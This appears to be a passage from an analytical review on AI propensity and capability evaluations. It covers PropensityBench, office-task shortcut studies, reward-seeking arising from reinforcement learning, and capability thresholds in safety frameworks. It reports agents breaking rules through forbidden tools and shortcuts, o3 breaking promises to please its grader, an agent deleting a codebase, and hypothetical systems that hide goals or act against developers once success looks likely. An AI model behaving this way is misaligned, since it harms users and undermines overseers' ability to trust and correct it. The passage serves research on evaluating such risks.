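A test of propensity has to give the model a real choice. In PropensityBench, Sehwag and colleagues designed the harmful tool to need no input, so any agent that can call a tool can break the rule. The safe tool needs information that the agent must first collect with other tools, and a program checks that the agent can obtain all of it.

The agent can also do neither and declare that it can't complete the task safely. GPT-4o did this in 52.1% of the rounds and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.2%. But because the harmful tool is easier to use, a weak model might turn to it after failing to collect what the safe tool needs. The score would count this as a harmful propensity, even though a lack of skill contributed to it.

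Ability also matters in the simulated office work, where the agent has to discover the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that when they block the permitted route, the results depend partly on whether a model can get around the block. Agents took the shortcut in 17.6% of those runs but completed the task in 12.0%, so some evidently broke the rule and still failed. Others may have looked for a shortcut without finding one, and the scoring software would record them as obedient.

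In its report on the blocked budget task, GPT-5.5 described the transfer of credits as outside the official workflow, so it had found the shortcut and declined it. One run does not show that it did the same in the other 167, but it makes inability a less likely explanation for its score of zero.

### A correlation of 0.10 from twelve models

PropensityBench offers one of the few direct comparisons between general capability and harmful choice. It uses each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, as the measure of capability. Sehwag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.10 between models' ratings and their rates of harmful choices, and conclude that capability is "largely decoupled" from safety.

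The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the correlation. In the text, 0.10 is the correlation between capability and safety, but in the chart's caption it is the correlation between capability and harmful choice. The difference matters little, because either way capability would account for only 1% of the variation between models. The larger problem is the small sample of twelve models.

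The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r from n cases is to convert it to

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). With r = 0.10 and n = 12, z is 0.10 and its standard error is 0.33. The 95% interval for z therefore runs from −0.55 to 0.75, and converting back gives correlations from −0.50 to 0.64. If the sign is the other way round, the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.50. The data are compatible with capable models being much safer, much more dangerous or neither. It would take about 385 models for a correlation of 0.10 to be distinguishable from zero.

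Even this interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats the twelve models as independent, but three come from Google and four from OpenAI, and models from the same company often share training data and methods. The three Google models used the harmful tool in 68.0% to 79.0% of tasks, and the four OpenAI models in 10.5% to 46.1%. Such large differences between companies could hide a relationship among models from the same company.

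Comparing stronger and weaker models from the same company avoids part of this problem.

| Pair of models | Harmful tool used by the stronger model | Harmful tool used by the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 and o3-mini | 10.5% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | 55.4% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The stronger model made fewer harmful choices in two of the three pairs and more in the third. Three pairs are too few to establish a trend, but they count against the idea that more capability always leads to more harmful choices, or always to fewer.

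The same model can also misbehave more in some subjects than in others. OpenAI's o4-mini used the harmful tool in 31.3% of cybersecurity tasks but only 4.3% of biosecurity tasks, and other models showed the same pattern to varying degrees. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that models may find and justify a quick, harmful solution more readily in cybersecurity because they have trained heavily on code. If so, greater competence in a subject would directly make models more likely to break rules there.

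But the agents did not need to work out which tool was harmful, because their instructions named it and described what it did. Rates were also high in tasks about AI systems copying themselves or gaining resources. Sehwag and colleagues attribute those rates to safety training that may not have covered such behaviour. Incomplete safety training could explain the cybersecurity results just as well.

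The 0.10 figure supports only the conclusion that, in this group of models, ratings of general chat quality were a poor guide to how often a model would use a forbidden tool under pressure. It is weak evidence about planning competence, which LMArena does not measure separately, or about how fully a model uses its abilities when there is no rule to break.

### Too few models appear in both kinds of study

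Another approach is to compare planning scores from one study with results from another. The planning study by Corrêa and colleagues shares one model with the office simulation, one with PropensityBench, and three with the desktop tasks by Shayegani and colleagues, which test whether agents go ahead with a request they should question.

| Model | Planning tasks solved, out of 360 | Result in the other study |
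|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | Took the undesirable action in 54.1% of desktop tasks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | Took the undesirable action in 57.7% of desktop tasks |
| GPT-5 | 205 | Took the undesirable action in 45.5% of desktop tasks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | Used the harmful tool in 79.0% of PropensityBench tasks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | Took the shortcut in 16.7% of office tasks |

These results don't show whether better planners take more shortcuts. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best planner tested and took many more shortcuts than most of the other office agents, but GPT-5.5, which took none, was not in the planning study. If GPT-5.5 plans better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same shortcut rates would suggest that better planners take fewer shortcuts. Gemini 3 Flash, which Google sells as a faster and cheaper model, took the shortcut about as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so something Google's models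 have in common may affect shortcut-taking more than their planning does.

The tests behind the two Gemini Pro rows also differ too much for their rates to be compared, so the drop from 79.0% to 16.7% is not evidence of progress.

The three models from the desktop tasks can at least be compared with one another. The best planner, GPT-5, took the undesirable action least often, but the worst planner did not take it most often. Even if the two rankings had matched or reversed exactly, the evidence would have been weak, because with three models that would happen a third of the time if planning and this behaviour were unrelated.

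A single exception is enough to disprove the rule that better planners always pursue their goals more fully. In Zheng and colleagues' study of long research-engineering tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after about a fifth of the time allowed. So a very good planner can leave much of its ability unused, at least on tasks of that kind. GPT-5.5 stopped about as early but never took a shortcut in the office, which is further evidence that full effort and rule-breaking are different tendencies.

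A joint study should measure both quantities in the same models, with the same agent software and similar limits on reasoning. It would need many more models than any of these studies used. Researchers need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. The models should come from several companies, with stronger and weaker versions from each, so that differences between companies are not mistaken for effects of ability.

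The measurements also have to be precise, because random error hides a real relationship. If each test has a reliability between 0 and 1, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 between them would appear as 0.30. Rare behaviour is especially hard to measure reliably. GPT-5.5 scored zero for shortcuts in 168 office runs, but even if all those runs were independent, its true shortcut rate could still be almost 2%.

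Such a study should measure full effort, persistence over time and rule-breaking separately, since each may relate to planning differently. It should also check that every model can use the shortcut. Even then, a correlation would not show whether better planning makes a model pursue its goals more fully. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model differently, for example by rewarding valid plans on short tasks, and then measuring how the copies behave on long assignments with no reward.

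### How training can strengthen a trait that nobody rewards

Planning and goal pursuit could rise together without either causing the other. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts at tasks more common. Those attempts may tend to involve both a sound plan and a lot of effort, so the training could strengthen both planning and goal pursuit.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes the average of a trait. Let s be the amount of some trait in a model's output and T its average over all outputs. A training step makes some outputs more likely and others less likely. Let ω be the factor by which it multiplies an output's probability. If each output keeps the same amount of the trait, the average changes by

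ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance between the two. The trait becomes more common if the outputs that training strengthens tend to have more of it than the others.

Suppose, for example, that a model keeps working after a first failure in half of its attempts. These persistent attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. One training step multiplies the probability of every successful attempt by 1.2 and of every failed one by 0.8. On average, it multiplies the probability of a persistent attempt by

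0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04.

The share of persistent attempts therefore rises from 50% to 52%, although the grader rewarded only success. Many such steps could make a model much more persistent.

The same calculation shows why rule-breaking need not increase with planning and persistence. Forbidden shortcuts that help an attempt succeed will become more common if the grader scores only the result, but rarer if it fails every attempt that uses one, even while planning and persistence continue to improve. A grader that rewards correct answers but penalises long ones could also produce a model that plans better but gives up sooner.

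Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a simple simulated model that chose among 16 answers to each of 512 prompts. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but the researchers made a second trait correlate with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, but it could not rise if no answer had it to begin with.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that each included a user's suggested answer. The researchers varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time, and rewarded the model only for answering correctly. They measured sycophancy by how far a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it on a separate set of 512 questions. The changes in sycophancy during training closely matched the equation's estimates.

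The match is good evidence that the estimation method works, but the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and would hold for any kind of training. Researchers can use it to calculate the effect of a training step only once they know how the step changed the probability of each output, so they can't use it to predict which traits will accompany success. Whether persistence accompanies good planning in a large model is therefore still an empirical question, and researchers can't answer it by studying a half-billion-parameter model that follows hints in arithmetic.

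### Varied training and general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., 2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research and collaborators from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

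Suppose, for example, that a developer can reward 1,000 successful attempts. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there may be rewarded all 1,000 times. If they come equally from 100 environments, a trick that works in only one can be rewarded at most ten times. A strategy that works in every environment, such as first working out what the grader will reward, can still be rewarded all 1,000 times.

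*Physics of RL*, a forum post, explores this idea in a simplified mathematical model. It finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial rarity and variety are both on logarithmic scales, so each time reward-seeking becomes ten times rarer at the start, variety must increase by a roughly constant factor.

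The result depends on how well a strategy carries over from one environment to another. A commenter on *Physics of RL* summarised the condition by saying that reward-seeking has to transfer better than a model can learn the local skills. Another pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments but has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of much of planning. Checking that an action is possible before taking it helps with block stacking, software and travel booking, so varied training should strengthen it too.

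If the argument is right, the same varied training could improve general planning, increase persistence and make a model try harder to satisfy its grader. Scores for pursuing the assigned goal would probably also rise, since finishing the task usually earns the reward. But the model might be pursuing the reward rather than the task. In that case, the two quantities would rise together in ordinary tests, but the apparent pursuit of the user's goal could disappear when the grader would reward something else, as it did in the promise test with the late version of o3.

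Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies a similar argument to models that aim at whatever training selects for, such as reward. Such a model's single goal applies in every context, so training may reinforce that goal in more circumstances than it would a narrow habit. A model that seeks reward only to protect a hidden long-term goal also has this advantage. However, it needs extra reasoning about when to stop seeking reward, and that reasoning may weaken because training never uses it.

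The prediction about varied training does not prove that competence and pursuit are linked. A framework can correctly explain why each trait becomes more common without showing that the two usually become more common together. The prediction also assumes fixed computing power, but companies often increase the amount and variety of training at the same time, and a model that gets enough practice in every environment may still learn the local skills.

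The direct evidence is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew during the o3 training run they studied, which fits the argument. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum author vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with released versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

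This counts against the idea that any such training makes a model seek reward. It is weaker evidence against the role of variety, because Olmo 3's training may have been less varied or less extensive than o3's. Finding no effect with this method is also ambiguous. A more direct test would train several copies of one model with equal computing power but different numbers of environments, then measure planning, effort and reward-seeking in each.

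## Which quantity tracks risk

People who assess AI risk disagree about whether to look first at what a model can do or at what it tends to do. The answer affects which tests a company runs before releasing a model and which results would make it hold the model back. Competence here means skill at planning and at anything else a harmful action would need, such as hacking or biology. Propensity means the tendency to choose a harmful action when other actions are available.

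### The argument for competence

The argument for putting competence first has three premises:

1. A system cannot do harm that is beyond its abilities, so competence sets an upper limit on the harm.
2. A new prompt or a little further training can change a system's propensities, while its competence stays much the same.
3. A company needs test results that will still hold while people are using the model.

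If all three are true, the company should judge a model mainly by its competence.

There is good evidence that propensities change easily. In the simulated office work, two Gemini models took about two thirds fewer shortcuts when given a general reminder to report obstacles. Someone can also make a model more likely to misbehave, especially if its developer has published the weights, because then anyone can retrain it.

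Removing a competence by filtering the training data can last longer than suppressing it after training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses a study in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The model then resisted attempts to teach it the missing knowledge more than ten times as well as models treated after their main training. Methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model usually fail after a few hundred steps of retraining meant to undo them.

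One objection is that an upper limit is informative only when it is low. If a model cannot help design a pathogen, its willingness to do so doesn't matter. If it can, the limit is consistent with any outcome from no harm to a catastrophe. Similarly, a driving test is a poor way to identify people who would drive into a crowd, because most adults are able to and hardly any do.

Competence can also change after the tests. Sehwag and colleagues point out that models can gain skills rapidly through further training or new tools, and may hide the skills they have. A defender of the argument can reply that evaluators should assume a model is somewhat more able than it appeared. This is reasonable if the margin is large enough, but that is hard to know in advance.

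The premise that an agent's competence sets an upper limit on the harm it can do is weakest for accidents. In July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase, which the *Singapore Consensus* cites as an example of irreversible action. Deleting files takes very little skill, so the agent's competence hardly limited the harm, and a more competent agent might have noticed what it was about to do.

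### The argument for propensity

The opposing argument starts from the differences between models:

1. The leading models are all becoming competent enough to do serious harm.
2. They still differ greatly in how often they choose a harmful action.
3. A measurement can separate dangerous models from safe ones only if the models differ on it.

Propensity would then be the better guide to which models are dangerous.

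The office tasks fit this argument. Ten models finished nearly all the tasks that could be completed by a permitted route, so they looked almost equally competent, but their shortcut rates ranged from zero to 17.3%. Competence also spreads quickly, since open models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

Sehwag and colleagues compare judging the risk from a model to judging the risk from a person, which involves intent as well as ability. They want evaluators to move from asking what a model can do to asking what it would do, and they think the answer matters even before a model has the dangerous skill. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, used the harmful tool in about 58% of their tasks before any pressure began. It could hardly carry out a sophisticated attack, but a more capable successor with the same tendency could.

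The argument accounts for which model is riskier than another, but not for how large the risk is. If, in the same month, every leading model became able to break into banks, a competence test would show no difference between them, even though each would pose more risk than before.

Models also probably still differ in competence. The office tasks were designed to be easy, so nearly every model could finish them. On the 360 harder planning tasks from the 2023 competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88 more than DeepSeek-R1. A harmful project that takes weeks would resemble these planning tasks more than the office tasks.

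Third, measured propensities may not carry over to ordinary use. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their results could mislead people who read them as estimates of risk in deployment. If a different prompt would reverse the ranking of two models, a buyer can infer little from that ranking about which model is safer in their own workplace.

PropensityBench can't settle the dispute either, because it holds competence fixed by giving every agent a harmful tool that works. It therefore can't show that competence is unimportant, and Sehwag and colleagues don't say that it is. They object to relying on capability tests alone, and they want propensity tests to be a condition of releasing advanced models.

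### Multiplying the two

A third view is that neither quantity tracks risk by itself. To do deliberate harm, a system must choose a harmful course of action and must also succeed at it. A system that always tries and always fails does no harm of this kind, and neither does one that could easily succeed but never tries. If c is the chance that it chooses a harmful course in a given task, and s is the chance that it succeeds once it has chosen, then

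chance of harm per task = c × s.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking depends on a system having both the ability to gain power and a flawed objective that leads it to try.

The table applies the formula to three imaginary models. The first model's c of 0.167 is Gemini 3.1 Pro's shortcut rate in the office tasks, but the other numbers are invented.

| Imaginary model | c | s | Chance of harm per task | Expected harms in 100 tasks |
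|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless but clumsy | 0.167 | 0.4 | 6.7% | 6.7 |
| Careful and skilled | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9% | 0.9 |
| Fairly careful and unskilled | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.2 |

The reckless model is about seven times as risky as the careful and skilled one, although it succeeds less than half as often. Ranking by competence would therefore put these two in the wrong order. Ranking by propensity puts them in the right order, but it would wrongly rate the unskilled model in the last row as riskier than the careful and skilled one.

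What matters is how many times larger one model's value is than the other's. The reckless model chooses harm 16.7 times as often as the skilled model, which succeeds 2.25 times as often, and 16.7 / 2.25 is about 7.4. Taking logarithms gives the general rule:

log(chance of harm) = log c + log s.

Whichever of propensity and success rate varies by the larger multiple accounts for more of the difference in risk, so both of the earlier arguments can seem right. Among models released in the same year, success rates at a moderately hard action may differ twofold and propensities fiftyfold, so propensity explains most of the difference in risk. Over several years, the chance of success at a difficult cyberattack might rise from 0.1% to 50%. Even if propensity fell from 4% to 1% in that time, the risk per task would be 125 times as high.

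Small risks per task also add up. If each task has a chance p of causing harm and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one harm in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of doing harm on each task, its chance of doing harm at least once in 100 independent tasks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the risk per task would have to be about 0.01%. The office study's 168 runs per model are too few to confirm a rate that low.

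### Weak points of the multiplication

The 63% figure assumes that harms occur independently, but copies of one model share the same weights and so the same tendencies. Suppose that a model does harm only when it works with one particular accounting program, which one company in a hundred uses, and that it always does harm there. If each of 100 companies gives it 100 tasks, the average rate is still 1% and the expected total is still 100 harms. But one company suffers all of them, whereas about 63 companies would suffer at least one if the harms were independent.

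Dependence thus makes it less likely that any given user is harmed and more likely that many harms happen together. This may not matter much for minor harms, but it matters a great deal if the harms reinforce one another, as when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The formula also treats all harms as equally bad. A better version adds up the different kinds of harm, with dᵢ as the damage from kind i:

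expected damage per task = c₁s₁d₁ + c₂s₂d₂ + …

Suppose an agent tries to misuse a colleague's account in 5% of its tasks, succeeds 90% of the time, and causes $1,000 of damage when it does. The expected damage is $45 per task. If it also tries to disable a safety system in one task out of 10,000, succeeds half the time, and causes $10 million of damage when it does, the expected damage rises by $500 per task. The rarer behavior adds about eleven times as much, but would probably never occur in a test of ordinary length. A more competent system may also succeed more often and do more damage when it succeeds, both of which increase the expected damage.

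The most serious weakness is that c can depend on s. A skilled agent may have less reason to break rules because it more often finds a permitted way to finish, but it may also notice more shortcuts. Which effect is larger probably varies by task.

A system might choose harm only when it expects to succeed. Suppose it acts against its developers whenever its chance of success is above one half. While that chance is 0.4, testers would measure its propensity for harm as zero. When the chance rises to 0.6, the system acts, and the risk jumps from zero to 0.6. An evaluator who multiplied the old propensity by the new competence would still predict no risk. The example is extreme, but it shows why good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence of how a much stronger one will behave.

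### Harm that no system chose

An agent can cause many kinds of harm without choosing to, for example by misreading a file name, losing track of its task or contradicting a decision it made an hour earlier. Hägele and colleagues expect such failures to be typical of advanced AI on complex tasks, because the errors of the models they tested were less consistent when the models reasoned for longer. If they are right, measuring how fully a model pursues its goals would miss much of the risk.

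The formula can make room for accidents. Let a be the chance of accidental harm in a task where the system does not choose a harmful course. Then

chance of harm per task = c × s + (1 − c) × a.

Greater competence usually raises s but lowers a. A hypothetical agent with c = 0.01, s = 0.4 and a = 0.02 has a total risk of 2.4% per task, and deliberate harm makes up 17% of that risk. If further training raises s to 0.9 and lowers a to 0.005, the total risk falls to 1.4%, but the share from deliberate harm rises to 65%.

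Hägele and colleagues could answer that accidents will not become rarer in this way, because people give more capable systems longer and harder tasks, in which small errors have more time to accumulate. This is plausible, but it depends on how quickly people give models harder work, and experiments on models cannot determine that.

They also give a more theoretical reason. A language model that writes or acts moves through a very large space of possible states. They think it will take considerable effort to make an AI reliably work towards a fixed objective, because nearly all systems that move through such a space do not work towards one. This argument alone is not very reassuring. Companies do make that effort, because customers want agents that finish their work, and what is true of nearly all possible systems may not be true of the ones that training selects.

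Their position is closer to Carlsmith's than it first appears. They divide a model's consistent error into two parts:

bias = deviation from the training objective + deviation of that objective from what the developers wanted.

They believe that inconsistency and the first kind of deviation could both shrink towards zero as models improve. If developers train for the wrong thing, the second kind would remain and come to make up most of the error. Such a model would competently and consistently pursue a flawed objective, which is Carlsmith's worry. Hägele and colleagues saw no meaningful flaw of this kind in the tasks they used, so their measurements are little evidence of how common such flaws will be.

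### When a person assigns a harmful goal

How goal pursuit affects risk depends on where the harmful goal comes from. In the simplest case, a user asks an agent for help with a crime, so the agent needs no harmful goal of its own. Here, c is the chance that the agent complies.

When a criminal assigns the goal, fuller pursuit of it raises the risk. An agent that tests its malicious program once and stops will do less damage than an equally skilled one that keeps improving it. A refusal, which everyone except the criminal should want, would count as very weak pursuit of the goal.

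The argument for using competence to track risk is strongest for deliberate misuse, because a determined user can raise the chance that the model helps. If a model accepts a dangerous request 1% of the time and its answers are independent, a user who asks a hundred times has a 63% chance of getting help at least once. Users can also look for wordings that work better. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Refusals still have some value, since developers have made them much harder to get around and many would-be criminals may give up.

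A high goal-directedness score on a harmless task, such as building block towers, suggests that once a model's refusals have failed, it will make good use of whatever relevant skills it has to help a criminal. The score doesn't show whether the model will agree to help in the first place.

### When an agent pursues a harmless goal past a rule

In the second case the user's goal is harmless, and the danger lies in how the agent achieves it. Sehwag and colleagues built PropensityBench on the assumption that an agent trying to complete its task, without malice, will treat a harmful action as the quickest way to finish when it is under pressure. Agents gave four kinds of explanation for using the harmful tool: the task was important, the pressure was great, the benefits outweighed the risks, or the organisation would be better off. A language model sorted these explanations, which may not give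 the real causes of the agents' behaviour.

Everitt and colleagues also see a danger in goal-directedness, arguing that many ethical principles depend on it being only partial, so that the end does not justify every means. They expect developers to find their score useful both as a training target for making agents more autonomous and as a warning sign. They acknowledge that training for a higher score could increase the risk, but think that understanding the risk clearly matters more, since companies have many reasons to build more goal-directed models anyway.

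Fuller pursuit of a goal can raise or lower the risk that an agent breaks a rule. Suppose a half-hearted agent fails by the permitted route in 30% of its tasks and breaks a rule in 10% of those failures, or 3% of all tasks. A more determined agent fails by the permitted route in only 10% of its tasks but breaks a rule in 20% of those failures, or 2% of all tasks, so it is safer. If somebody blocks the permitted route in every task, the determined agent becomes the riskier one, because it breaks a rule in 20% of tasks and the half-hearted agent in 10%.

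A company could therefore make its agents safer without making them less determined by keeping permitted routes open, giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck, and training them to give rules more weight. In the office tasks, GPT-5.5 tried the permitted steps and never took the shortcut, so a model can be persistent and still follow rules. How fully a model pursues its assigned goals affects the risk here, but how often it takes a shortcut when the permitted route fails is a more direct measure of that risk.

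### When a system pursues a goal of its own

The third case concerns Carlsmith most. A system has acquired a goal in training that nobody assigned, and it gains power or resists correction to pursue that goal. If the system gave more weight to its assigned goals and less to its own, the risk would usually fall, even though the same change helps a criminal in the first case.

A system's measured pursuit of assigned goals is poor evidence of whether it has a hidden goal. A loyal system scores high because it pursues what its users want. A system with a hidden goal may also score high, because working hard on everything its users ask keeps it in use, earns it trust and gives developers no reason to retrain it.

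Suppose that one system in ten has a dangerous hidden goal. A test of diligence gives a high score to 90% of the loyal systems and 80% of the others. After a high score, the chance that a system has a hidden goal is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.09.

The test has lowered the estimate only from 10% to 9%. A low score would raise it only to 18%, and training for short answers could also produce a low score.

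Everitt and colleagues accept this limit and think it would also be valuable to measure how fully models pursue goals they acquired in training, but nobody can list those goals in advance. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, scientists still largely don't know whether today's most advanced systems have coherent goals, so alignment research in practice concentrates on whether they behave as intended.

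Better evidence would come from situations in which the assigned goal and the suspected one call for different actions. The tests of o3's beliefs about its grader created such situations for one suspected goal, pleasing the grader, and found a gap of 78 percentage points in how often the late version broke a promise. A careful system with a different goal could still pass these tests. For such a system, competence at planning, deception and hacking sets an upper limit on risk that evaluators can at least try to estimate, but its propensity remains largely unknown.

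### Capabilities and propensities in policy documents

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission describes the code's safety chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

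The chapter, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, lists capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. It doesn't give a general definition of a capability but lists 14 examples, including long-horizon planning. It defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns" and gives ten examples, including harmful resistance to changes of goal, lawlessness and "goal-pursuing", which the chapter itself puts in quotation marks. The chapter thus separates planning from goal pursuit, much as researchers do. It also counts a lack of reliable performance as a propensity, although many researchers would call it a lack of competence.

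Companies that sign the code commit to evaluations of their models' "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are features of a model's situation, such as its access to tools. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies must normally set risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", though they may add propensities. This follows from the AI Act, which defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities.

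Two other commitments address objections to relying on competence. Companies must add a safety margin to allow for later gains in capability and for tests that missed some of what a model can do. They must also give outside evaluators access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, if one exists. Testing a model without refusals comes closer to measuring what it could do for a user who had bypassed them.

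Company frameworks also rely mainly on capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares the frameworks of twelve developers. OpenAI's framework has two levels for biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement capabilities. A capability is High if it "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented ones. Meta's and Microsoft's frameworks have similar levels. Magic, a smaller company, uses numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks. Cohere's framework is an exception because it bases its levels on the likelihood and severity of harm in context.

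Some of the twelve companies' frameworks cover loss of control as well as misuse. Google's includes misalignment but links it to instrumental reasoning, which is a capability. xAI's lists loss of control and sets its thresholds by scores on public tests of dangerous capabilities. These are the 2025 versions of the frameworks, and companies may have changed their thresholds since. The Future of Life Institute (2025) dates OpenAI's framework to April of that year and Google's to September.

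Capability thresholds make sense as a first filter. Since c can't be more than 1, the chance of deliberate harm can't be more than s. If a model has a 0.1% chance of success at an attack, the risk per task is at most 0.1%, whatever the model tends to do. If the chance of success is 90%, the limit is also 90%, which rules out almost nothing, so the company needs to know what the model tends to choose and what safeguards surround it. With a framework that contains only capability levels, a company can decide when to start worrying but can't compare the safety of two highly capable models.

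Propensities remain optional partly because the EU code requires tiers to be measurable, and propensity tests are not yet very dependable. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates existing studies by how well they measure what they are meant to measure and whether their results would hold elsewhere. It finds only weak plausibility for loss-of-control scenarios, and attributes this to immature tests rather than low risk. A regulator could hardly base a legal threshold on a score like o4-mini's in PropensityBench, which almost quadrupled when the researchers gave the harmful tools more innocent-sounding names.
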